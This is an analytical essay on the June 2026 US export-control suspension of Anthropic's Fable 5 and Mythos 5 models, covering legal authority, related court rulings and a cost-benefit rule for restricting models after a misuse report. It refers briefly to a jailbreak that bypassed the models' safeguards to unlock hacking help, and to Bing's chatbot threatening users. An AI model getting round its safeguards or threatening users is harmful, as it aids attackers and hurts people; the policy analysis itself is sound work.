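BIS first used is-informed letters against AI hardware in 2022. On 26 August, the government told Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, that it needed a licence to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China or Russia. Nvidia told investors that officials wanted to prevent military use and that about $400 million of sales that quarter were at risk. Its rival AMD received a similar instruction. Six weeks later, BIS published a general rule covering chips above set performance levels, whoever made them.

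Those letters were easier to defend than the one to Anthropic. They concerned named countries and objects that physically crossed a border. The letter to Nvidia also covered any future chip about as powerful as the A100, so the company could work out which products needed a licence. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic named two models and gave no measure that the company or a competitor could apply to other models.

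Later chip letters followed trade policy more closely. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits. Nvidia warned of charges of up to $5.5 billion. By July officials had assured the company they would grant licences. In May 2025 BIS also sent letters restricting sales of chip-design software to China, then withdrew them about five weeks later as part of a trade deal. The risk of Chinese military use can hardly have changed much in that time. Such letters are convenient for bargaining because BIS can send them without publishing evidence, which is a reason to be careful about treating one as proof of danger.

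### The two legal grounds for the June letter

In his letter of 12 June 2026, Lutnick cited section 744.22 of the export regulations, the military-intelligence rule, and the power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The requirement would last until BIS revised or withdrew it in another letter, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic could apply for licences through BIS's ordinary website, but regaining hundreds of millions of users that way would be slow.

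The military-intelligence rule applies to a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Lutnick's ban covered all foreign nationals, including civilians from countries outside that set, such as Norway. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that he did not explain which military-intelligence uses the two models made possible.

The government could answer that the rule covers diversion as well as direct use. The officer in Moscow could open an account that appeared to be in Norway, and Anthropic had no reliable way to detect it. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for its fear, but says that using this rule to cover every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose, is unprecedented. The diversion argument would also support restricting Americans' access, which the order formally left untouched,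 because the officer could just as easily have pretended to be American.

The interim-control power has no list of countries, so it could fill that gap. But the government can use it only if it has identified the models, or a category that includes them, as an emerging technology. In 2018, BIS asked for public comments on AI as a possible emerging technology. This early step did not establish that any particular kind of model was essential to national security.

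This affects whether other agencies had to be involved. Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that an is-informed letter needed no interagency review. According to S&P Global, he contrasted such letters with licence applications, which the State, Defense and Energy departments review. His answer fits the military-intelligence rule, which lets BIS write to a company by itself, but it fits interim controls less well. The letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process before treating the models as an emerging technology, and if not, what entitled it to skip that process. Kessler's reported testimony does not answer that.

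### Whether using a model is an export

Both powers apply only to exports and similar transfers, so the order's legality also depends on whether Anthropic exports anything when a foreigner types a question into Fable. Rozenshtein separates three things the government might want to control: the model's weights, its answers, and access to the running model.

Export controls apply most clearly to a model's weights, because the weights are the technology itself. Sending a copy abroad is an export, and an American company that gives the weights to a foreign engineer in California has made a deemed export. Fable's users never receive the weights, so a control on the weights alone would mainly have affected Anthropic's own foreign staff, including researchers it might need to repair the safeguards. Lutnick exempted those employees from the Mythos 5 restriction two weeks later.

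Access is much harder to treat as an export. Under the regulations, a deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing. Harvard Law Review compares a Fable user to someone using ordinary cloud software, who sees the results but not the program. Mayer Brown lists three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that took the same approach to remote software. Companies had relied on these opinions for years, and they were still on the BIS website in June 2026.

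In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled technology. Opponents of the order can fairly ask why Congress would need that law if BIS already had the power. The government could reply that legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt about what existing law allows, and that a bill passed by one chamber can't change what existing law means.

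The government's best argument about access may be distillation, which means training another model on the original's outputs, because access on the scale this requires might transfer some of the technology. Harvard Law Review doubts this, because the regulations exclude object code (the version of a program that a computer runs) from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. Distillation is also a poor reason to ban people who use the model for ordinary tasks, such as help with a spreadsheet. Limits on the number of requests would address it more directly.

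Rozenshtein suggests that the answers themselves might count as technology. An answer explaining how to develop controlled hacking software could be information "necessary" for its development. This theory avoids the problem of release because the user certainly receives the answer, but Lutnick did not mention answers in his letter or specify which controlled items they would help someone build. The theory would also justify a ban on all foreign access only if Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous answers. The legal argument would then depend on the same evidence as the technical dispute, namely how far the jailbreak reached and whether it unlocked anything new.

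Anthropic had another possible defence, because the regulations exempt published software that is widely available. Harvard Law Review calls this defence plausible, but it seems weaker than the other objections, since Anthropic has never published Fable's weights and offered Mythos 5 only to approved partners.

### Was the authority plausible?

Three days after the order, Rozenshtein called the legal authority for it "facially plausible" but warned that the facts were murky. He had filed a brief for Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon and had good reason to be sceptical of the administration, which makes his concession more persuasive. He wrote before the letter was public, so outsiders could not yet see that it relied on the military-intelligence rule.

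In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, export lawyer Dilyn Loveless argued that if officials believed a jailbreak could give foreigners new hacking abilities, the cautious course was to stop the export first and judge the technical merits later. Export control usually works this way. But the argument assumes that there was an export to stop, and the strongest objections are to that assumption.

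Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described the order as an unprecedented application of export law to the mere use of a model. Harvard Law Review found the order's legal basis novel and uncertain, and called it a "considerable stretch" to treat a chatbot's reply as a release of the model. BIS probably had the power to control the weights but had a weak case for restricting ordinary users. A court might still have upheld the whole order, because an agency can change its interpretation of its own rules, and a judge limited to correcting clear violations may let a doubtful interpretation stand.

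The government had other powers. The Treasury can restrict some cloud services through sanctions, as it has done against Russia, but sanctions law protects the flow of "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead define the worrying capabilities and publish a temporary control category for them. BIS did something similar in January 2020 for software that trains AI to analyse satellite images, restricting it immediately and taking comments afterwards. Officials can therefore act quickly without sending a private letter.

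### A lawsuit without a ruling, and no new rule

Anthropic negotiated with the government over the order, and the only known lawsuit came from a customer. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company, had built its software for lawyers on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada. Legion sued in Washington on 23 June, saying that the shutdown threatened its survival and that it could never regain the lost ground in such a fast-moving industry, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It asked the court to cancel the order and planned to seek a temporary block.

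Legion argued that the order went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act and other laws allow, MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) reports. It also invoked the legal protection for informational materials. Fable returned on 1 July, and Legion dropped the case before any judge ruled on these arguments. Its lawyer Diana Shutzer said that the case was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. She was speaking for her client, and the government may have had evidence it did not share, but the case ended before it had to show a court any.

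Lutnick justified withdrawing the controls by citing BIS's evaluation of the diversion risks "now presented" by the two models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The wording implies that the risk had fallen since 12 June. Without a published evaluation from either date, outsiders can't tell how much it fell or whether the new classifier was responsible.

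BIS does not appear to have published a rule on access to AI models since then, and no second letter restricting a model had become public by early December 2026. A second letter may still exist, because such letters are private unless the recipient discloses them. Kessler told Congress in July that he expected more rules on the release of frontier models. He also said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary review process in the president's June order.

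The threat of an order may be enough to restrict a model. On 26 June, while Fable was still offline, another developer released its new models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Mayer Brown reports that the developer did so at the government's request. It may well have agreed anyway, but a request is harder to refuse just after BIS has shown what it can do. A restriction obtained this way doesn't have to meet any legal test, and there is no order for a court to review.

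### When courts examined the evidence

Courts have looked closely at the evidence in some national security cases where the APA did apply. In January 2021 the US Defense Department put Xiaomi, the Chinese phone maker, on a list of companies it linked to China's military. The listing would have required Americans to stop investing in Xiaomi. The company sued, and the government had to show substantial evidence for its decision.

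The department relied mainly on Xiaomi's heavy investment in 5G and artificial intelligence, and on a Chinese government award that named its founder, Lei Jun, an "Outstanding Builder of Socialism with Chinese Characteristics". Judge Rudolph Contreras found this evidence unpersuasive because many consumer electronics companies used 5G and AI, and about 500 entrepreneurs had received the same award. He also observed that the department had not used its listing power for almost two decades, which made its claim of urgency harder to believe. He blocked the listing in March 2021, and the department agreed to drop it in May.

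Luokung, a Chinese mapping company, won a similar ruling from Contreras that May. The department had cited the company's dealings with Chinese state bodies, but the judge held that the law required something closer to control by the state or military, which ordinary business contracts did not establish. The department also dropped Luokung from the list.

Both listings failed because the facts, even if true, did not support the conclusion. A misuse report can fail in the same way if officials prove that someone bypassed a model's safeguards but not that doing so increased what they could do. In Xiaomi's case, the government had to produce its reasons, and a judge found the weakness by comparing them with the law. The government can issue an is-informed letter without producing its reasons or having a judge review them.

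Xiaomi and Luokung won in court, but other companies have lost. Congress replaced the listing law with a broader one, and in 2025 a trial judge upheld the listings of the drone maker DJI and of Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars. On Hesai's appeal, however, the D.C. Circuit held in August 2026 that the government must give notice, disclose its unclassified evidence and accept a written reply before it labels such a company a security risk, unless it shows a particular need for urgency. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued nine days after that ruling, describes this rule and applies it to Anthropic.

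### Two rulings on the Pentagon's case against Anthropic

That order came from Anthropic's other dispute with the government. In March 2026, after Anthropic refused a contract term allowing the military to use Claude for any lawful purpose, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two separate laws. Anthropic had to challenge the designation under each law in a different court, and the courts reached opposite results on much the same evidence.

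In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, calling the government's record "slim". The entire rationale was in a four-page memorandum that Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote after President Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic's witnesses said, and the government did not dispute, that the company can't reach a model once the military has installed it and that the department tests each new version before using it.

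Lin thought Anthropic could easily have cleared up the misunderstanding if the department had asked beforehand. This is direct evidence for letting a provider reply, even briefly, before an order takes effect.

Government lawyers also argued that AI models are too vast and "opaque" for the department to evaluate like hardware, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. That may be true, but they conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other company's model, so this risk could not explain why the department had singled out one supplier.

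Lin also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. Michael had counted the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as part of the risk, and Hegseth had publicly accused it of "arrogance". Their other conduct did not suggest they feared sabotage. Days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to use a law that would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a possible contract and wrote that they were "very close here".

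The D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the government on 25 September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's finding that the department had "ample support" for its conclusion. The judges accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble but thought them irrelevant. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour every time it trains a new version, and the department could not keep using old versions forever.

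Much of the disagreement between the two courts comes from the different laws they applied. The law before Lin concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system. The law before the D.C. Circuit can apply to anyone who might "manipulate" a product to deny its use, and the majority read that word to include open, honest restrictions. Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term is good evidence that it would restrict how the military used Claude, but poor evidence of sabotage. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant deceptive and intentionally subversive acts. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, warns that ordinary licence terms could now lead to a supplier being treated as a security risk.

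The rulings on retaliation are harder to reconcile. The D.C. Circuit agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but concluded that the department had excluded the company for refusing the contract term. Lin had decided that officials wanted to make an example of a critic. Her account explains more of what officials said and did, particularly the ban on military contractors doing any business with Anthropic, which went far beyond replacing a supplier.

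The judges in Washington had said in April that the case raised "novel and difficult questions", including what counts as an urgent national security interest (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026), but they largely avoided answering that question. They said any error by the department in skipping advance notice under the procurement law was harmless because Anthropic had since seen the evidence, replied and lost. They also held that the Constitution allowed a later hearing because of the need for speed. A provider in a similar position would therefore gain little from proving that the government should have heard from it sooner, unless it could also show that an earlier hearing might have changed the decision.

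On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. For now the designation under the second law stands.

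These cases concerned military purchasing, and a government has more freedom in choosing what to buy than in banning sales to the public. The D.C. Circuit's refusal in April to suspend the designation still suggests how an emergency challenge to an export order might go. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Even on an accelerated schedule, they took more than six months to decide the case. Lin had blocked the other designation within weeks, so speed depends heavily on the court.

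Anthropic could also have brought a retaliation claim over the June letter, because the exemption from the APA does not block constitutional claims. Rozenshtein notes that Hegseth celebrated the export order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company, and that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. The evidence against retaliation is that Lutnick, not Hegseth, issued the order, and he had a real jailbreak report. He also lifted the controls after 18 days, which an official who wanted to punish the company would have had little reason to do.

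## Weighing a false alarm against the cost of delay

Emergency powers and export law let officials restrict a product but rarely require them to, so officials still have to decide whether a restriction would prevent more harm than it causes. They can make this comparison with four rough estimates.

### The decision rule

- *p* is the probability that the misuse report is true.
- *H* is the harm people would do with the model each day if the report is true and nobody restricts the model.
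- *r* is the share of that harm the restriction would prevent.
- *C* is what the restriction costs each day, including the losses of lawful users.

Comparing harm with cost requires putting both in the same unit, such as millions of dollars. Regulators routinely put a price on deaths, although doing so may seem callous. US agencies often value a prevented death at more than $10 million.

If the official leaves the model alone, the expected harm is *p* × *H* a day. If the official restricts it, people lose *C* for certain, and some misuse happens anyway. That remaining harm is *p* × (1 − *r*) × *H*. Restricting is therefore better when

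*p* × *H* > *C* + *p* × (1 − *r*) × *H*

which simplifies to

*p* × *r* × *H* > *C*.

The threshold, the probability above which a restriction is worthwhile, is *p* = *C*/(*rH*).

Suppose a restriction does 10 units of harm a day and real misuse would do 200 units of harm. If no other model offers the same help, the restriction might prevent 90% of the harm from misuse. Restricting the model is then justified when the chance of danger is above 10/(0.9 × 200), or about 5.6%. In the earlier example, the chance of danger was about 3% after a competitor's report and 37% after an independent reproduction. On these numbers, a government would be justified in testing the model after the report and restricting it after the reproduction.

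If other models offer almost the same help, most attackers will switch to them. With *r* at 0.05, the restriction prevents at most 10 units of harm a day, which equals the harm it causes. The threshold is 100%, so even if an official were certain that the report was true, the restriction would have no net benefit.

Officials should therefore put as much effort into estimating *r*, by running the same tasks on other models, as into confirming the report. To avoid discounting the harm twice, they should include in *H* everything criminals do with the model, even what they could have done with another one, because *r* already accounts for that part.

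Lawful users can switch models too, which lowers *C*. But a business may have to rebuild its software around the replacement, while an attacker needs only one tool that works. Similar models therefore probably reduce *r* more than *C*.

American judges, on average, equated reasonable suspicion with a probability of 42%. A threshold of 5.6% is far below that, and even 37% is lower. But the percentages may describe different claims. An official can have strong evidence that a jailbreak creates a serious risk, which is all that some laws require, and still think that harm is unlikely. If a law requires proof of the harm itself, the official must wait for it even when the calculation supports acting sooner.

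### When a one-day hold is worthwhile

An official can also restrict the model for one day while someone tests the claim, then extend the restriction only if the test supports it. To see when this makes sense, suppose the provider needs 20 days to repair the model and the values of 10, 200 and 0.9 still apply. As in the earlier example, the test succeeds 95% of the time if the danger is real and 5% of the time if it isn't.

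The table gives the total expected loss over the 20 days from both misuse and any restriction. The two columns are for the competitor's report and for one from a careful researcher, which put the chance of danger at about 16%.

| What the official does | Competitor's report (3%) | Careful researcher's report (16%) |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the model alone | 119 | 621 |
| Tests for a day with the model available, then decides | 37 | 153 |
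| Holds the model for a day while testing, then decides | 42 | 135 |
| Restricts the model for all 20 days without testing | 212 | 262 |

Whoever makes a report, testing it is much better than ignoring it or imposing a long ban. Testing catches most real dangers after one day, and when a test doesn't confirm the report, it usually spares lawful users 19 days without the model.

The same 5.6% threshold determines whether to hold the model during the test. A hold causes 10 units of harm. Based on the competitor's report alone, it would prevent about 5 units, so the model should stay available. Based on the researcher's report, it would prevent about 28, which justifies a hold.

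If someone has posted the jailbreak online, weaker evidence may justify a hold, because many people may try the jailbreak before the provider can respond. Even the competitor's report would be enough if a real danger would do more than about 370 units of harm on the first day.

However, switching a model off can cause damage that remains after it is switched back on. Suppose this adds a one-off loss of 20 units. A one-day hold then causes a total loss of 30 units, the threshold rises to about 17%, and the careful researcher's report falls just short of justifying the hold. The one-off loss matters most for short holds because it is the same whether the model is off for a day or a month. Blocking only the affected function would reduce that loss.

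A hold also lasts at least as long as the test, so if the testers need five days, lawful users lose at least five days of access. An official who has already shut down a famous product may be reluctant to restore it if the result is inconclusive.

These numbers offer some support for what the US government did on 12 June 2026. Amazon's jailbreak gave attackers little that they couldn't get elsewhere, but officials feared that someone might extend it to unlock hacking abilities that only a Mythos-class model had. If they put the chance of that at 10%, a restriction would have prevented 18 units of expected harm a day while causing 10. That would justify keeping Fable offline while testers tried to extend the jailbreak, as British testers had done with a different Fable jailbreak within days. It is a weaker argument for an order with no end date.

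### A vaccine pause and a tomato warning

On 13 April 2021, US health agencies recommended a pause in the use of Johnson & Johnson's Covid-19 vaccine. Six women had developed rare blood clots in the brain along with a low platelet count, and one had died. With more than 6.8 million doses given, the agencies acted on less than one reported case per million. They lifted the pause ten days later, after finding 15 cases among about 8 million doses, and added a warning to the vaccine.

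Six cases were stronger evidence than so small a number would usually be, because clots and low platelets rarely occur together and European regulators had just linked the same combination to AstraZeneca's vaccine, which used similar technology. The pause also did little harm, because Johnson & Johnson had supplied less than 5% of the doses given in the United States and most people could get another vaccine. These alternatives lowered *C* without lowering *r*, since patients do not seek out blood clots. Alternatives to an AI model lower *r* as well, because a criminal who loses access to one model will look elsewhere.

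The agencies used the ten days well. Doctors reported more cases and learned that heparin, a common treatment for clots, could make these patients worse.

The pause did damage confidence. In YouGov polls, the share of Americans who thought the Johnson & Johnson vaccine was safe fell from 52% to 37%, although opinions of the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines hardly changed. Some people who wanted a single-dose vaccine may have gone unvaccinated. But the danger was real, and by March 2022 the agencies had confirmed 60 cases and nine deaths. That May they limited the vaccine mainly to people who couldn't or wouldn't take another.

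The FDA made a more expensive mistake in June 2008, when it warned Americans not to eat several kinds of raw tomato during a salmonella outbreak. In interviews, sick people had mentioned eating raw tomatoes more often than healthy people did. Shops and restaurants threw their tomatoes away, but new cases kept appearing. Investigators then looked at groups of people who had fallen ill after eating at the same restaurants, and eventually found the bacteria on jalapeño and serrano peppers from Mexico.

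The FDA lifted the tomato warning on 17 July, about six weeks after it began. More than 1,400 people had confirmed infections, and growers put their losses at over $100 million. Investigators never ruled out that tomatoes were a source early in the outbreak, but they didn't find the outbreak strain on any tomatoes.

Officials were right that something was making people ill, but the tomato warning probably prevented few illnesses. Tomatoes and peppers are often eaten together in salsa, and people remember the tomatoes. An official investigating a cyberattack could similarly blame the AI model in the news when the attackers had used another one. Infections continued after the warning, which suggested that it had missed the source, but this evidence came slowly because cases took weeks to reach the authorities. If a government withdraws a model and attacks continue at the same rate, it should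 suspect that it has restricted the wrong thing.

### What the Fable suspension cost

Fable was offline for about 18 days, and nobody has published a full estimate of what that cost. The best evidence concerns Anthropic. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) compared forecasts made before and after the order. Its central estimate of Anthropic's annual revenue rate in May 2027 stayed at $93 billion, partly because the company's fast-growing programming tool, Claude Code, ran on models the order didn't cover.

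The order mainly made bad outcomes more likely. FutureSearch cut its estimate of the chance that Anthropic would list on the stock market by late May 2027 from about 88% to 78%. Its pessimistic estimate of the company's value 90 days after listing fell from $750 billion to $627 billion, then recovered to about $720 billion once the government lifted the order. Anthropic priced its shares on 18 November 2026, about four weeks earlier than the central forecast, so the feared delay never happened. These are one forecaster's judgements and can't measure the loss exactly, but they suggest that a long or permanent ban would have hurt investors much more than the suspension did.

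Anthropic's later accounts don't show the loss either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reported third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the previous quarter. He considered this growth slow by Anthropic's standards and blamed stronger competition, unpopular models and customers' worries about how Fable stores their data. The third quarter began on 1 July, the day Fable returned, so any sales lost during the suspension belong to the second quarter. His figures imply that second-quarter revenue averaged roughly $127 million a day, or about $2.3 billion over 18 days. Anthropic's other models stayed on sale throughout the suspension, so it must have lost far less than that.

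Some customers said that losing Fable seriously harmed them. In *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*, Thubron reports that Legion LegalTech, which sued the government, called its harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". Legion had a reason to overstate the harm because it wanted to win its lawsuit, and it can't have relied on Fable for long because the model had been on sale for only three days. Legion could also have gone back to an older Claude model. Withdrawing a model after a year on the market would do much more damage.

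Other businesses faced legal work that could outlast the suspension. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warned that companies might need controls on every internal tool that sends requests to a restricted model, because a foreign employee could be using the model indirectly.

The order's most serious harm may have been to defenders. *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026) lists the chief executive of the security company Sophos and Chris Wysopal of Veracode among the signatories of the open letter against the order. If their teams found fewer flaws during those 18 days, attackers may have had longer to exploit the flaws the teams missed, though nobody has identified a break-in that Fable would have prevented. The signatories also said that other models could do similar work. If that is right,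 the order did little to stop attackers, but defenders also lost less than the signatories implied.

Foreign governments and customers lost confidence in American suppliers. Bracy reports that British MP Al Carns said British companies had been testing the model and hospitals had been piloting it. French presidential candidate Bruno Retailleau called the order a wake-up call. Both politicians had reason to dramatise the event. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued that the order gave other countries a reason to build their own AI. The loss of confidence could last long after the model came back, especially if the settlement is the fragile truce that Bove (2026) describes in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

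The harm the suspension prevented is even less certain. No government or company has publicly reported an attack that used Amazon's technique. Anthropic's comparison tests suggest *r* was low for the jailbreak as Amazon found it. At an *r* of 0.05, the suspension would have been worthwhile only if misuse would have done at least 20 times as much harm each day as the suspension did.

### How quickly misuse can build up

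A government that delays a restriction for a day needs to know how much damage attackers could do in that time. In 2024, before AI agents could run most of an attack, the security company CrowdStrike found that criminals who broke into a network took an average of 48 minutes to get from the first computer to another. Officials who learn of an attack in progress can't wait a day for test results, but they can have the provider block the attackers' accounts while testing goes on.

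*H* depends on how many attackers know the technique and how many victims they can reach, as well as on the speed of each attack. One more day may make little difference if only the reporter knows a jailbreak, but if it is spreading on criminal forums, each day of delay could do more harm than the last.

Amazon hadn't published its technique in June 2026, but criminals could easily have found it on their own because it was little more than asking Fable to fix code. A day's delay was therefore less safe than it looked. Investigators could have estimated how many people were already using the technique most quickly by searching Anthropic's records for similar requests. Many of those requests would have come from ordinary programmers, so investigators would also have needed to look at what each user did next.

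### How much evidence AI policy should wait for

Researchers disagree about how strong the evidence of AI's dangers should be before governments regulate it. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 other academics, argued that governments should require a high standard of evidence about risks before adopting "highly committal" policies. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell replied that too high a standard can make governments neglect serious risks and stop them from collecting the evidence they need.

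Casper and colleagues base part of their argument on the history of tobacco and fossil fuel companies, which spent decades calling for more research as a way to put off regulation. They quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who came to regard demands for scientific proof as "a formula for inaction and delay". They also observe that five of the 17 academics had ties to AI businesses that the 2024 article didn't disclose. The article later carried a notice that some authors had other, unspecified affiliations.

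Those ties are a reason to check the academics' argument carefully, but they don't make it wrong. The tobacco comparison also fits emergency orders less well than general regulation. Tobacco companies denied a danger that years of independent research had established. A misuse report may be a day old and come from a competitor, who may gain from a false alarm just as the provider may gain from delay.

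Casper and colleagues argue more persuasively that AI companies hold much of the evidence and can choose what to release. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers also tend to study what is easy to measure. A record of safe operation can be misleading too. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. If officials treat missing evidence as a sign of safety, they reward companies for not looking for problems.

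Casper and colleagues therefore distinguish between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, and process rules, which govern how they do it. They argue that thin evidence can justify postponing a substantive rule but is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because process rules produce evidence. Their 15 proposals include registering the most advanced models, reporting serious incidents and documenting how to shut a system down. If such a rule proves unnecessary, the main loss is the time companies spent on paperwork.

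Many supporters of evidence-based policy agree that industries have used uncertainty as an excuse for inaction, and they want governments to encourage testing before release, collect reports of harm and protect independent researchers from legal threats. But they put more weight on capability gain, which they call marginal risk, than Casper and colleagues do. Some also want governments to decide in advance which evidence will lead to which response, so that people who disagree about how likely a danger is can still agree on what to do if the evidence appears.

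Withdrawing a model is clearly a substantive measure, so both sides could agree to hesitate when the evidence is weak. An order to preserve logs or give testers access is closer to a process rule, and both sides could support it on the basis of a report alone. Their disagreement matters most when the evidence is still thin after the first tests. The decision rule requires strong evidence when a restriction is burdensome or would prevent little harm, and much less when the restriction is light and the danger is great, so it doesn't automatically favour either side.

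### Objections to the calculation

The argument that even a tiny chance of a pandemic justifies withdrawing an AI model often confuses the total harm with the harm from one more day. Suppose a disaster would do 10 million units of harm and, if the report is true, there is a one in 10,000 chance each day that someone will use the model to cause it. *H* is then 1,000 a day. With *C* at 10 and *r* at 0.9, the threshold is about 1.1%, low enough for even the competitor's report to justify a hold. But if the daily chance is one in a million, *H* is only 10 and no amount of evidence would justify the restriction.

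The objection is right that a possible catastrophe can justify acting on very weak evidence, particularly because deaths are permanent and a government can later restore the model. Officials still need some reason to believe the daily chance of one is high. Otherwise, a company could get its competitor's model withdrawn just by describing a worse disaster. Officials should also ask whether the same calculation would justify restricting every model of similar ability. If so, the misuse report has added little, and the argument supports a general rule instead of an emergency order against one company.

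Another objection is that the probabilities are guesses. Casper and colleagues quote the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who consider it meaningless to estimate the risk from artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people at most tasks, because "we have no past data to calibrate our predictions". This criticism is weaker for misuse reports, because testers can try a jailbreak hundreds of times and compare the results with other models within days. But the chance that a criminal will use it and the damage that would follow are still largely guesswork. Even for the 737 MAX, which crashed twice in five months, regulators had firmer numbers than they are likely to have for a new jailbreak.

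Officials can deal with this by using ranges. Suppose they think *H* could be between 50 and 800 units a day, with *C* at 10 and *r* at 0.9. The threshold then lies between about 1.4% and 22%. A report with a 37% chance of being true justifies a restriction anywhere in that range, so officials don't need to settle the exact value of *H*. A report with a 3% chance of being true falls inside the range, so officials need better evidence. Writing the estimates down also lets others challenge them, which is harder when an official simply calls a risk "unacceptable".

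Repeated false alarms may also make people ignore later warnings, a cost the basic rule leaves out. In 2009 the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of past warnings had been false. To include this effect, let *W* be the lasting cost of one false alarm. A one-day hold is then worthwhile when

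*p* × *r* × *H* > *C* + (1 − *p*) × *W*.

If *W* is 40 units and the other numbers stay the same, the threshold rises from 5.6% to about 23%. The careful researcher's report no longer justifies a hold before testing, but the reproduced report still justifies a restriction.

*W* may be smaller for an order than for a tornado warning, because a provider has to obey an order whether or not it trusts the government. Still, after a false alarm, providers might share less with officials, and courts might become less willing to accept claims of urgency. Customers, however, would prepare for further restrictions. Bracy reports that after the June order, lawyer Brian Hengesbaugh advised companies to plan for AI models becoming unavailable. A business that can switch to another model within an hour loses much less if the government acts on a mistaken report.

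## Writing an order that fits the evidence and can be undone

An official who decides that a restriction is worthwhile must also decide how far it should go and how it will end. The order of 12 June 2026 handled both badly. It banned people Anthropic could not identify, and it was to last until the Commerce Department chose to withdraw it.

### Matching the restriction to the evidence

The table combines the practices of agencies that regulate food, mines, banks and exports, but no law contains this scale. The time limits are judgements based on how long the tests take and how long such agencies can act before a full hearing.

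| Evidence | Strongest restriction | Longest first period | What officials must show to renew it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An untested report | An order to preserve records and admit testers, plus a block on the affected function if the reporter is credible and the feared harm is severe | 48 hours | An independent tester has reproduced the behaviour |
| A reproduced bypass | A block on the affected function, or a cap on use | 7 days | The bypass gives a serious capability gain |
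| A reproduced bypass with a serious capability gain | Access for verified users only, or full withdrawal if nothing narrower would work | 30 days | The latest repair has failed independent tests, and other tools still can't do the same |
| Confirmed serious misuse | Immediate closure of the attackers' accounts, and full withdrawal if they keep returning and it would prevent much of the harm | 90 days | Attacks have continued or would probably resume, and lighter measures have failed |

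A prepared team can reproduce a jailbreak and run the same tasks on other models within about 48 hours. Finding out what else the jailbreak unlocks takes several days, so the second period is a week. Thirty days is the longest that the FDA can normally detain food, and it would have been long enough for the repair to Fable. The last period is the longest because a government with independent proof can wait longer before holding a full hearing, as the Supreme Court allowed in the case of the indicted banker.

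A case can start on any row. If a victim's records match the provider's logs on the first morning, the misuse is already confirmed and officials needn't wait for a laboratory test.

On this scale, officials could have blocked one function of Fable for a week from 12 June, assuming the NSA had reproduced Amazon's jailbreak. Testers would have spent that week comparing Fable with other models and trying to extend the technique. Anthropic's later comparison suggests the block would have lapsed on 19 June, unless the testers had turned the jailbreak into something worse.

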